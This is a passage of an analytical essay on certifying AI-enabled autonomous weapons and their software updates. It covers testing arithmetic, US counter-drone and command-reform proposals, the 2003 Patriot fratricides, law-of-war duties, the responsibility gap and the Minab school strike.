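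Testers must also look for new operating states, which describe what the weapon is doing, such as searching, diving or aborting. The state transition matrix lists which states can follow which. The search-again function adds a transition from diving back to searching, and the directive says that such a change may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. The rule suits this function, because a munition that resumes its search may end up over a different road. But retraining would not trigger the rule, because it changes what the munition dives on without adding a state or transition.

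The Army also has to work with the research office and the director of operational test and evaluation to arrange monitoring that detects when a change in the weapon or its surroundings requires more tests. Good monitoring could have revealed the canvas problem. However, the director decides which data to collect after the initial tests and which new states to test, and the director's office has lost most of its civilian staff.

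### How much testing fits between versions

Those who argue for fast updates usually cite the war in Ukraine, where drone developers and jamming crews keep responding to each other, so a guidance method that works one month may fail the next. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in US training and doctrine.

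The pace differs from weapon to weapon, but simple arithmetic shows what each pace allows. Suppose testers can stage ten independent live trials a day, spend half the time between versions on testing, and see no failures. The rule of three then gives these results:

| Time between versions | Days of trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Days of use before the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
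| 2 weeks | 7 | About 4% | 7 |
| 6 weeks | 21 | About 1.4% | 21 |
| 6 months | 91 | About 0.3% | 91 |
| 2 years | 365 | About 0.08% | 365 |

None of these schedules comes close to demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Even with two years between versions, the bound is about eight times too high. Live trials of each version therefore cannot rule out rare failures, whoever runs them.

A week of trials can still catch frequent faults. If an update made the interceptor fail in 1 engagement in 20, 70 trials would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing it. If the fault appeared in 1 engagement in 1,000, the chance would be only 7 per cent.

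Some evidence can also remain valid after an update if engineers design the weapon for it. If a separate component enforces the interceptor's two-kilometre boundary and five-minute time limit, retraining the recognition software doesn't change that component. Testers then need only confirm that the two parts still work together. But if the same model recognises targets and decides when to turn back, every retraining could change both functions. To keep pace, a certifier should therefore be involved in the weapon's design.

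### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 tries to save time by having officials reuse earlier approvals. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers government contracting, describes its main rules:

- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Officials must use test results and clearances from other services and agencies to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat.
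- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force.
- If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's front office.
- Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals.

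Much of this is sensible, since two services gain little by testing the same interceptor twice against the same drones, and a request should not go unanswered for months. The memorandum also says that buying or delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

The rule on repeat reviews is harder to apply to learned software. An engineer can often tell from the drawings whether a new battery or a stronger propeller creates a new risk. With a retrained classifier, an official who must show new risk before starting a review may be unable to do so, because the review is how that risk would be found. Regression tests, which rerun old tests on new software, could provide early evidence, and a certifier could treat any new error on them as a material change.

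Reusing test results for "the same threat" has a similar weakness. The busy depot and the quiet one may face identical hostile drones, but the interceptor would wrongly attack a hundred times as many aircraft at the busy one. A test result should carry over only where the friendly traffic and the background are also similar.

Treating delay as a risk is reasonable, but the paperwork makes approving easier than refusing. An engineer who refuses must justify the decision to the task force in writing, while ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for one who approves. Requiring a short written reason for both decisions would leave a record of hasty approvals as well as slow refusals.

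The corrected copy dated 5 November mainly changed who handles the legal work. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Previously, they were to go to a deputy general counsel who served the portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The correction also removed a statement that the task force was part of the manager's organisation. But the Department of War's June memorandum had already placed the task force's director under the manager. If that arrangement still holds, the task force, which collects refusals and stores shared hazard assessments, answers to the official who has to deliver the weapons.

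The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. Those rules had already loosened in the United States. A December 2025 policy gives commanders discretion to defend military airspace against drones, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Commanders with more freedom to act need more reliable information about what their interceptors can do.

### Project Agincourt

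Hegseth is also trying to reduce delay by bringing developers, testers and users together. On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had developed unmanned systems.

National Law Review expects three groups to share the work. The portfolio manager's office would handle technology development and developmental testing. A joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment, and the services would do most of the buying. Developmental and operational testers would thus stay in separate organisations, but the task force that judged whether the interceptor worked for ordinary soldiers would also deploy it.

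In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". According to MeriTalk, they also promised that systems would "not be declared ready on paper". Their approach would expose an interceptor that passes its tests on a flat range but fails when soldiers use it. However, a competition ranks interceptors against each other, and the best one may still attack too many friendly aircraft.

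The letter would also let each regional commander choose a different mix of systems, since the Pacific and Europe need different ones. That makes military sense, but someone would have to test each new combination of weapon, place and enemy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. A committee staff member quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) said the Pentagon had long debated whether to centralise such work at first and later hand it back to the services. The staff member thought a four-star command would help the Pentagon "integrate and go fast". PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, says the bill would make the command's head the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems.

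The same bill would require the department to have a review process for autonomous weapons and AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Much would depend on whether officials outside the new command ran that process.

Congress had not passed a defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 by 5 December 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the command, AUTOWARCOM, among the unresolved differences between the two chambers. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate vote to begin debate on its version failed that month, and the Senate has not taken the bill up since. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that committee leaders were still negotiating a joint text. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing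 AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for including the command in the bill as shaky. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January expires, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will control the committees that write the next one.

The command's funding is also uncertain. Its start-up money was due to come from a separate budget bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*), but the White House budget director has since conceded that the bill will probably not pass (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

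According to National Law Review, the president can still create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the wider budget and buying powers may need legislation. The November planning memorandum, which Vincent obtained, calls for a nominee by 7 January.

### What a month's delay costs

The main argument for merging certification with use is that waiting for updates does harm. Suppose 100 depots each face one hostile drone a month, and half of these drones approach over woodland, where version 4.2 is no help. Other defences stop 50 per cent of the woodland drones, and version 4.3 would raise that to 90 per cent. Delaying the update by a month would therefore result in 20 more hits.

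Suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that version 4.3 has a hidden fault that makes it attack 1 in 1,000 non-hostile aircraft. Releasing the update at once would then add an average of 0.25 wrong engagements across all 100 depots in the first month if every depot is quiet, with 50 non-hostile aircraft a month, and 25 if every depot is busy, with 5,000. The quiet depots should almost certainly get the update now, but waiting may well be better at the busy ones, particularly if some of the aircraft carry people.

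The cost of delay therefore depends on the place, and a certifier should not hold back an update everywhere because it is dangerous somewhere.

Merging the two authorities also speeds up learning. A soldier who sees the interceptor miss at dusk can tell a developer the same evening and may be able to try a fix within days. If the report has to pass through a certifying office in another city, details get lost and the soldier may stop reporting. Users also know which faults matter. Engineers might spend a month improving long-range performance when the unit needs the interceptor to launch ten seconds sooner.

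The Pentagon leadership's acquisition reform makes speed of delivery "our organizing principle", as quoted in Hastings (2026), *Discussion on Hegseth memo*. Under a draft of the reform, every review "must justify its existence" by showing how it speeds up delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. A technical authority that did its job well would struggle to pass that test, because refusing to certify a bad interceptor delays it. The authority could reply that finding a fault on a test range takes less time than recalling the weapon from 100 depots, but nobody could show how much time a particular refusal had saved.

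### When users mark their own work

A unit that tests its own weapon may miss a rare fault even if it reports honestly. If version 4.3 has the hidden fault, each quiet depot can expect one wrong engagement about every 20 months. Most units would use the interceptor for a year without trouble and report that it worked. Across 100 depots, the fault would cause about five wrong engagements a month, but only someone who collected every depot's reports would see the pattern.

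A large command could collect those reports as well as an independent office could, but acting on them would be difficult. The general who found the pattern would have to announce that the command's own weapon was attacking friendly aircraft, withdraw it, and explain to units under attack why they had lost their protection. Some generals would do this, but the shuttle programme also had data on its own problems and kept granting itself waivers.

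Staff under a combined command have reason to be careful about what they report. The portfolio manager can already give formal input on the performance evaluations of people other organisations lend to unmanned systems work. If a tester on loan failed an important interceptor and the manager's schedule slipped, the manager could influence that tester's evaluation.

Commanders also have a stake in the decision, because their own soldiers suffer if a hostile drone gets through, while a mistaken engagement may harm the crew of a passing helicopter.

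Most of the benefit of merging comes from having engineers and users close together, which does not require them to share a superior. The certifying office could post two or three engineers to the unit, where they would watch the interceptor miss at dusk and talk to the developer the same evening. The civilian office would still control their pay, promotion and orders. Over time they might identify with the unit, so the office would need to rotate them, losing some experience as a result.

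### Approving changes in advance

A certifier that tested every update from scratch would fall behind. It could instead decide in advance which kinds of change need which evidence, much as TRW's independent test team published its conditions before any code arrived. For the interceptor, the scheme might look like this:

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence needed | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
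| No effect on flight or targeting | A clearer battery display | Automated regression tests | Developer, with notice to the certifier |
| Retraining within certified conditions | More pictures of the same drones against open sky | Regression tests and a fresh hidden test set | Certifier's engineer with the unit |
| New conditions | Woodland, night or a fourth type of drone | New live trials and a revised certificate | Certifying office |
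| Safety functions | The abort command or the boundary | Full retest of that function and its links to the rest | Certifying office |

Testers can check small changes mostly with regression tests, and a computer can run thousands of them overnight. The tests should include every failure that units have reported, so that a corrected mistake cannot return unnoticed. Testers also need to compare the old and new versions picture by picture. Suppose version 4.2 mislabels 10 of 1,000 pictures and version 4.3 mislabels 8. If 4.2 labeled six of those eight pictures correctly, the new version has introduced six errors despite its lower total, and one of those pictures might show a medical helicopter.

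A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Even if the developers never see the pictures, they learn a little each time a version passes or fails, and after 20 versions they may have accidentally tuned the software to the test. The certifier has to keep adding new pictures, preferably from recent operations, so units must save the images their interceptors record.

For retrained recognition software, a trial in shadow mode could provide far more evidence than live engagements. The depot keeps using version 4.2 while 4.3 runs in the background on the same camera feed and records what it would have attacked. A busy depot with 5,000 non-hostile aircraft a month would see 3,000 of them in about 18 days. If 4.3 would have attacked none of them, and the sightings were reasonably independent, the rule of three would put its rate of wrong attacks below about 1 in 1,000. The method cannot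 test how the interceptor flies or how an enemy would respond, and someone has to establish what each aircraft really was. The depot also has to keep relying on the old version during those 18 days.

Time-limited approval suits cases where waiting is too dangerous. The certifier could release version 4.3 to the quiet depots for 60 days, keep it in shadow mode at the busy ones, and tell commanders what nobody has tested. Units would need to keep version 4.2 ready so they could return to it within minutes. Hegseth's memorandum already allows approvals of this kind. Renewal could become automatic, so each one should require new evidence, such as a minimum number of recorded engagements that somebody outside the unit has checked.

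New targets and places remain the hard cases. If the enemy introduces a fourth type of drone on Monday, neither a separate certifier nor a merged command can produce reliable error rates for it by Friday. The certifier can state that the evidence is missing, and an official authorized to accept the risk can decide whether to use the interceptor anyway.

The scheme also depends on who assigns each update to a row of the table. A programme office under pressure will tend to classify retraining for woodland as more of the same. The certifier should therefore classify each change itself or, if there are too many, check a random sample of the programme's classifications every month.

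## Who answers when a certified weapon hits the wrong target?

A certified weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, even if the certifier keeps up with every update. Somebody then has to explain what happened, and perhaps answer for it. The best-documented case involves Patriot, a US Army air defence system that shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot had no certificate of the kind imagined for the depot's interceptor, but the Army had tested it and kept it in service for 19 years.

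### Two aircraft lost in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent out an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, says that the crew followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

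Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. According to that summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, grew more confident because they agreed with each other, and the command centre ordered the launch.

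The other account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied both incidents for the Army. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

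Blame depends on whether people made a bad decision to fire, as Central Command's account implies, or nobody decided to fire, as Hawley's implies.

Patriot did very well at its main task. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, some 4,000 for every enemy missile. Two wrong attacks in 41,000 sorties is a rate of roughly 1 in 20,000, and by the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 60,000 trials without an error. Even so, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft.

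### Which authority could have caught each cause

The British board named eight groups of contributory factors for the Tornado alone. The table combines them with the main causes that Hawley and the Defense Science Board describe. The last column is a judgement about who could have noticed the problem.

| Cause | Where it arose | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending jet met them | Design | Technical authority, with intelligence from commanders |
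| Automatic mode gave crews few points at which to intervene | Design | Technical authority |
| The Tornado's transponder could lose power without warning its crew | Design | Technical authority for the aircraft |
| Encrypted identification had worked badly in exercises | Testing | Exercises exposed it, but nobody secured a lasting fix |
| The battery went into action before its communications equipment arrived | Deployment | Operational authority |
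| The battery lacked codes for the unencrypted identification mode | Deployment | Operational authority |
| The Army taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Training | Trainers, with error rates from testers |
| Self-defence rules let crews fire on a misclassified friendly aircraft | Command | Operational authority, with error rates from testers |
| Return routes ignored the positions of Patriot batteries | Command | Air and land commands together |
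| Instructions misled aircrew about flying without a working transponder | Command | Operational authority |
| An officer readied launchers that were in automatic mode | Command, training and design | No single authority |

By this count, a technical authority acting alone could have caught two of the 11 causes, and an operational authority acting alone could have caught three. The other six arose from gaps between organisations' responsibilities.

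The classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. Engineers could have worked out that a descending jet would meet the criteria, but they needed intelligence staff to tell them which missiles they could safely leave out.

Responsibility for the routes was unclear because authority was split between two commanders. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. The Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return, but the planners had not considered where the Patriots were or how far they could shoot, and an engineer's certificate would not have prevented that oversight.

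The identification system's encrypted mode had performed poorly in many exercises, but the problem never received enough money and attention for a robust fix, which puzzled the Defense Science Board. Even without that fix, an engineer who controlled waivers could have refused to let Patriot treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy.

The history of Patriot's automatic mode is the best argument for a strong technical authority. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, so when it entered service the Army told units not to use automatic mode. Its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed minds, and Hawley's written warning in 1992 had no effect. In certification terms, the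 Army used software outside the conditions it was designed for, and the experts who objected had no power to stop it.

Later testing did not solve the problem either. *Not by widgets alone*, an earlier article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal (2011), reports that the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded from a later trial that Patriot demanded more expertise than Army training provided. By 2017, Hawley still thought training was too short, and software tests still produced incidents like those of 2003. Testers can find that soldiers need a longer course, but someone else has to pay for it and release the soldiers from other duties.

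Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittle software is a design problem and that certification before contract award would force developers to reveal their design choices. That would have helped with Patriot's automatic mode. *Machine Failing* (2024) adds that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only at the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. But Patriot also failed because of a missing radio link and a badly planned route, problems that appeared only when a particular unit went to a particular war. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and found that organisations can also use similar technology very differently.

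A certificate could still have connected some of these causes. It could have limited automatic engagement to times with working identification, full communications and few friendly aircraft nearby. The commander in Kuwait would then have known that the battery met none of these conditions reliably, and would have had to decide whether to use it anyway.

### Two duties under the laws of war

Two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, similarly separate the duty to review a weapon from the duty to verify a target. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

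More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it. Both must still verify targets, because that duty is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty. It is less certain that non-parties must review their weapons, as Article 36 requires of parties. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Article 36 arguably reflects custom too, but they acknowledge that scholars debate this.

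US policy imposes most of the same requirements as the treaty that binds Britain. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before development and another before fielding. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, attackers are to check that their information is reliable and confirm that they have the intended target. An American lawyer's daily work may differ little from a British lawyer's. But the US review requirement is less secure, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, while Britain would have to leave a treaty to remove its own requirement.

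A weapon can pass its legal review and still break the law in use. Assaad and Dorsey say that Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which help generate targets in Gaza, could in principle satisfy Article 36, and that the problem is how the military uses them. A system's use can also change. Maven, a US system first used to analyse video, became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it, a change that would call for a new review.

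### Why a certificate cannot discharge the commander's duty

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides target verification into four parts. For the loitering munition that hunts rocket launchers, they would look like this:

- **Gathering information:** the commander's staff find out what is in the area, and the munition's camera adds to this after launch.
- **Assessing its reliability:** the staff judge their sources, and the munition compares each object with what it has learned and scores the match.
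- **Legal characterisation:** people decide that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives.
- **Individuation:** somebody or something establishes that this particular object is a launcher and not a lorry.

A certificate helps most with the second part, because the commander can learn from it how often the munition confuses lorries with launchers. It cannot complete the fourth, because the object may not have been on that road when the engineer signed the certificate.

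Sari's argument rests on the wording of Article 57, which concerns the objectives an attacker is about to attack, not a class of targets. Similarly, under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a building on an approved target list does not complete its verification, because the intelligence has to remain current until the attack. If prior approval is not enough for a named building, it cannot be enough for a piece of software.

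Timing makes the commander's task difficult. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must make the legal assessments, and must therefore assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Sari replies that nobody can verify a specific object before the weapon has found one. If the law required humans to do all of the verification, every weapon that selects its own targets would be unlawful, which neither the Red Cross nor most states accept. He concludes that a machine may do parts of the verification if it can do them well enough, but that people must do them where they could feasibly do so with more confidence.

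On either view the legal duty stays with people, and Sari's reading does not make it easy to satisfy. He notes that states require different levels of certainty. Norway's manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. At its bolder setting, the imaginary munition detects 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for launchers, so an alarm multiplies the odds that the target is a launcher by 18. An alarm would therefore meet Norway's standard only where there was more than one launcher for every 18 lorries, or for every 60 at the cautious setting. The munition would have the same certificate on a military track in the hills and on a busy road, but an attack might be lawful only in the hills.

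The same difficulty affects the rule on proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander cannot weigh the harm from a particular strike without knowing what stands next to the launcher. Sari describes three options: the weapon can send its pictures to a person, make the judgement itself, or break off the attack when it detects civilians nearby. In his view, the first is slow and the second is beyond current technology. The third limits what the weapon can do. It also needs software that recognises civilians, and a certifier would have to measure that software's error rates.

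Article 57 requires commanders to try to spare civilians, but it does not require them to succeed. A commander who has read the certificate, stayed within its conditions and checked for civilian traffic may have obeyed the law even if the munition hits a civilian lorry. The certificate can also count against a commander who ignored it, because it shows what the commander could have known.

Britain's manual extends the Article 57 duty from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. An engineer who certified the software months earlier would ordinarily have none. Unless domestic law or employment rules provide otherwise, a separate technical authority could therefore make a serious mistake without breaking Article 57.

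### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that better-written rules would not solve the problem. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does if its makers and users could neither predict nor control it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. The programmer may have warned that the system would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

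A common reply is that the commander answers for releasing the weapon, much as an artillery officer answers for a shell that lands short. This works well if the commander knew roughly how often the weapon errs and used it anyway, but it is less fair if nobody had reason to expect the error.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued instead in 2016 that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, for instance between soldiers and civilians, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design. People accept that a few well-built bridges will fail, as long as somebody has set a defensible standard and engineers have met it. The comparison is helpful, but a lorry driver behind enemy lines, unlike someone crossing a bridge, gets nothing in return for the risk.

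The draft text that a UN expert group was discussing in June 2026 states that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that states and individuals remain accountable throughout a weapon's life. A state is already responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, whoever was at fault. But state responsibility doesn't determine who should lose a command. Criminal courts will seldom settle that either, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it.

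Known error rates make the responsibility gap narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. Nobody can predict which aircraft the depot's interceptor will wrongly attack, but the commander of the busy depot can expect about six such attacks a year, and whoever accepted that number can answer for it. The gap remains if nobody knew the rate, for example because the enemy introduced a decoy that no tester had imagined. Even then, investigators can ask why anyone used the weapon without better evidence.

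In practice, the accountability gap may have more to do with investigation. For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) interviewed 11 people across the Dutch army's operational, legal and technical fields and found that autonomous weapons would weaken accountability in the reviews that follow an attack. If nobody checks what a munition hit, nobody asks who should answer for a mistake.

### Would a split let people pass the blame?

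Critics say that a split lets commanders and engineers blame each other, while supporters say that named signatures make blame easier to trace.

The Patriot cases show that people can escape blame even when technical and operational authority are not formally split. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody. After the loss of the F/A-18, according to Hawley, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers, but Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

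Hawley also thought a reprimand unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Only the last person to give an order came close to being punished, but Hawley traced the crews' mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders. None of them had signed a public statement that automatic mode was fit for airspace full of friendly aircraft, so an investigator had no obvious person to question.

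An investigator with a certificate could begin by checking whether the unit used the weapon within its certified conditions and whether the weapon performed as certified.

| | Weapon performed as certified | Weapon performed worse than certified |
|---|---|---|
| **Within certified conditions** | Whoever accepted the known error rate answers | The certifier and developer answer first |
| **Outside certified conditions** | The question does not arise, because no certified rate applies | The commander answers first, unless nobody had passed on the limits |

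Separating the two authorities makes responsibility clearer than it was to investigators in 2003. If the interceptor rammed a friendly drone over woodland that its certificate excluded, the commander could not plausibly blame the engineer. Nor could the engineer blame the commander for a collision against open sky that happened because testers had counted 600 pictures from one flight as 600 trials.

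The table is harder to use after a single mistake. Suppose the interceptor is certified to make fewer than 1 wrong attack in 200 runs, and it makes one in its first 100. A weapon with a true rate of 1 in 200 would make at least one mistake in 100 runs about 39 per cent of the time, so a single mistake proves nothing against the certifier. Three or more would be good evidence, because the chance of that is only about 1.4 per cent. The investigator therefore needs records from every unit, including the runs that went well.

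An engineer who fears blame for signing may exclude so many conditions that no commander can use the weapon legally, or at least without taking the blame for whatever happens. The certifying office would need to explain each exclusion and offer to test the excluded conditions that matter most to users. A signature is also worthless if the signer did not examine the evidence, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

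No division of authority between engineers and commanders is enough to address causes like the Tornado's route, because two operational headquarters each did their own part and neither checked the combination. The British board recommended closer coordination, and the head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its transponder with a controller after take-off. Either of these ordinary remedies might have saved the crew. Splitting technical and operational authority could do some harm here if each side assumed the other was looking after safety.

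Taking a decision away from the people who made the mistake can also be dangerous. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a distant headquarters to approve a shot. No more missiles came, so the coalition suffered no losses from the restriction. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the crew to consent to each engagement.

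### When AI initiates and people monitor

Automatic mode may have been an early version of what US planners now expect more widely. The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine also says that the speed of war may require the force to adopt "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. This passage is in a chapter on the future, and a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously today.

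The doctrine still makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law. It warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It also says AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

Under such a system, the commander would set the area, the hours, the types of target and how confident the software must be to act, all before the fighting began. During the fighting, the main decision left would be whether to stop the software. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires the crew to act before it attacks, while its automatic mode attacks unless the crew intervenes.

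People are poor at this kind of supervision. The general who asked for Hawley's help described it as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley found that decision-makers often assumed a person sitting at the console was enough to ensure human control, and warned that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Supervision is harder when attacks come quickly. If AI initiated 1,000 attacks in a day, one person monitoring them would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working without a break would have about 14 minutes per attack, which may be enough to read a summary but not to look for new evidence.

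The choice of confidence threshold, such as the loitering munition's cautious or bolder setting, would then matter more than any button pressed later. A useful certificate would give the error rates at each tested setting and forbid all others. The commander would choose among the tested settings and sign for the choice, since there may be no later moment when anyone clearly decides to attack.

### The school at Minab

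On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials have given totals of 168 to 180. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that the US government had not confirmed any figure.

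As far as is publicly known, no autonomous weapon helped select the target. The case concerns decision-support software, which helps people choose what to attack. Directive 3000.09's senior review would probably not have covered that software, because the review applies to weapons.

Officials in the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the intelligence was out of date, although satellite pictures had shown changes there for almost a decade. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day left little time for checking. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff cut the time they spent on target lists from hours to minutes. The teams that assess civilian harm had lost staff, and none of their members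 reviewed the site.

The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir denied responsibility for the data or for finding flaws in it, and said there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks intelligence for signs that a target is unsuitable.

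The only public official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials, but the department had not released it by 21 September. Until it does, the account of AI's part in the strike comes mainly from anonymous officials.

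If that account is right, staff at Central Command and the company that made their software each thought checking for outdated intelligence was somebody else's job. A certificate for Maven could have settled this with one line stating whether the software checked for outdated intelligence and how often it found it. Somebody at Central Command would still have had to read that line and assign a person to look at the pictures.

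## How would proposed certification schemes divide the decision?

People who want certificates for autonomous weapons disagree about whether they should cover the weapon, its target, the software at the point of sale, or the soldiers who use it. That choice largely determines who signs the certificate and what a commander may do afterwards.

### What four proposals would certify

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, called for "meaningful human certification" in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She was responding to campaigners who want such weapons to stay under meaningful human control. Cummings doubted that a pilot under fire, or a distant operator with seconds to decide, has much meaningful control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

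Cummings therefore wanted people to exercise control earlier, in two layers. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, the weapon would have to identify and engage that kind of target more reliably than a human could. Both the manufacturer and the military branch buying the weapon would certify it to international standards, which did not yet exist. Manufacturers would also lose their indemnity for battlefield accidents.

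The two layers help classify failures. Cummings thought the Tomahawk missile already met the design standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, and that errors occurred only when people chose the wrong target or entered it wrongly. If officials' account is right, the strike on the school at Minab was such an error, and no test of the missile would have caught it.

To apply a "better than human" standard, somebody must first measure how often people err at the same task. The interceptor's imaginary certificate, with its upper bound of 1 in 200, would show that it beats soldiers who ram a friendly aircraft once in 100 flights, but not that it beats soldiers who do so once in 1,000. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* also objects that a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where, so nobody can compare a machine directly with a person. A fairer test would compare soldiers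 who have the interceptor with soldiers who use older equipment.

Cummings also thought that people would be obliged to use such a weapon if it proved superior to them. The technical finding of superiority would then largely settle the operational decision about whether to use it.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, applies the word "certification" to people. Deveraux, a strategist at the US Army War College, thinks that existing policy covers the development of autonomous weapons but tells commanders too little about using them. The framework has four parts:

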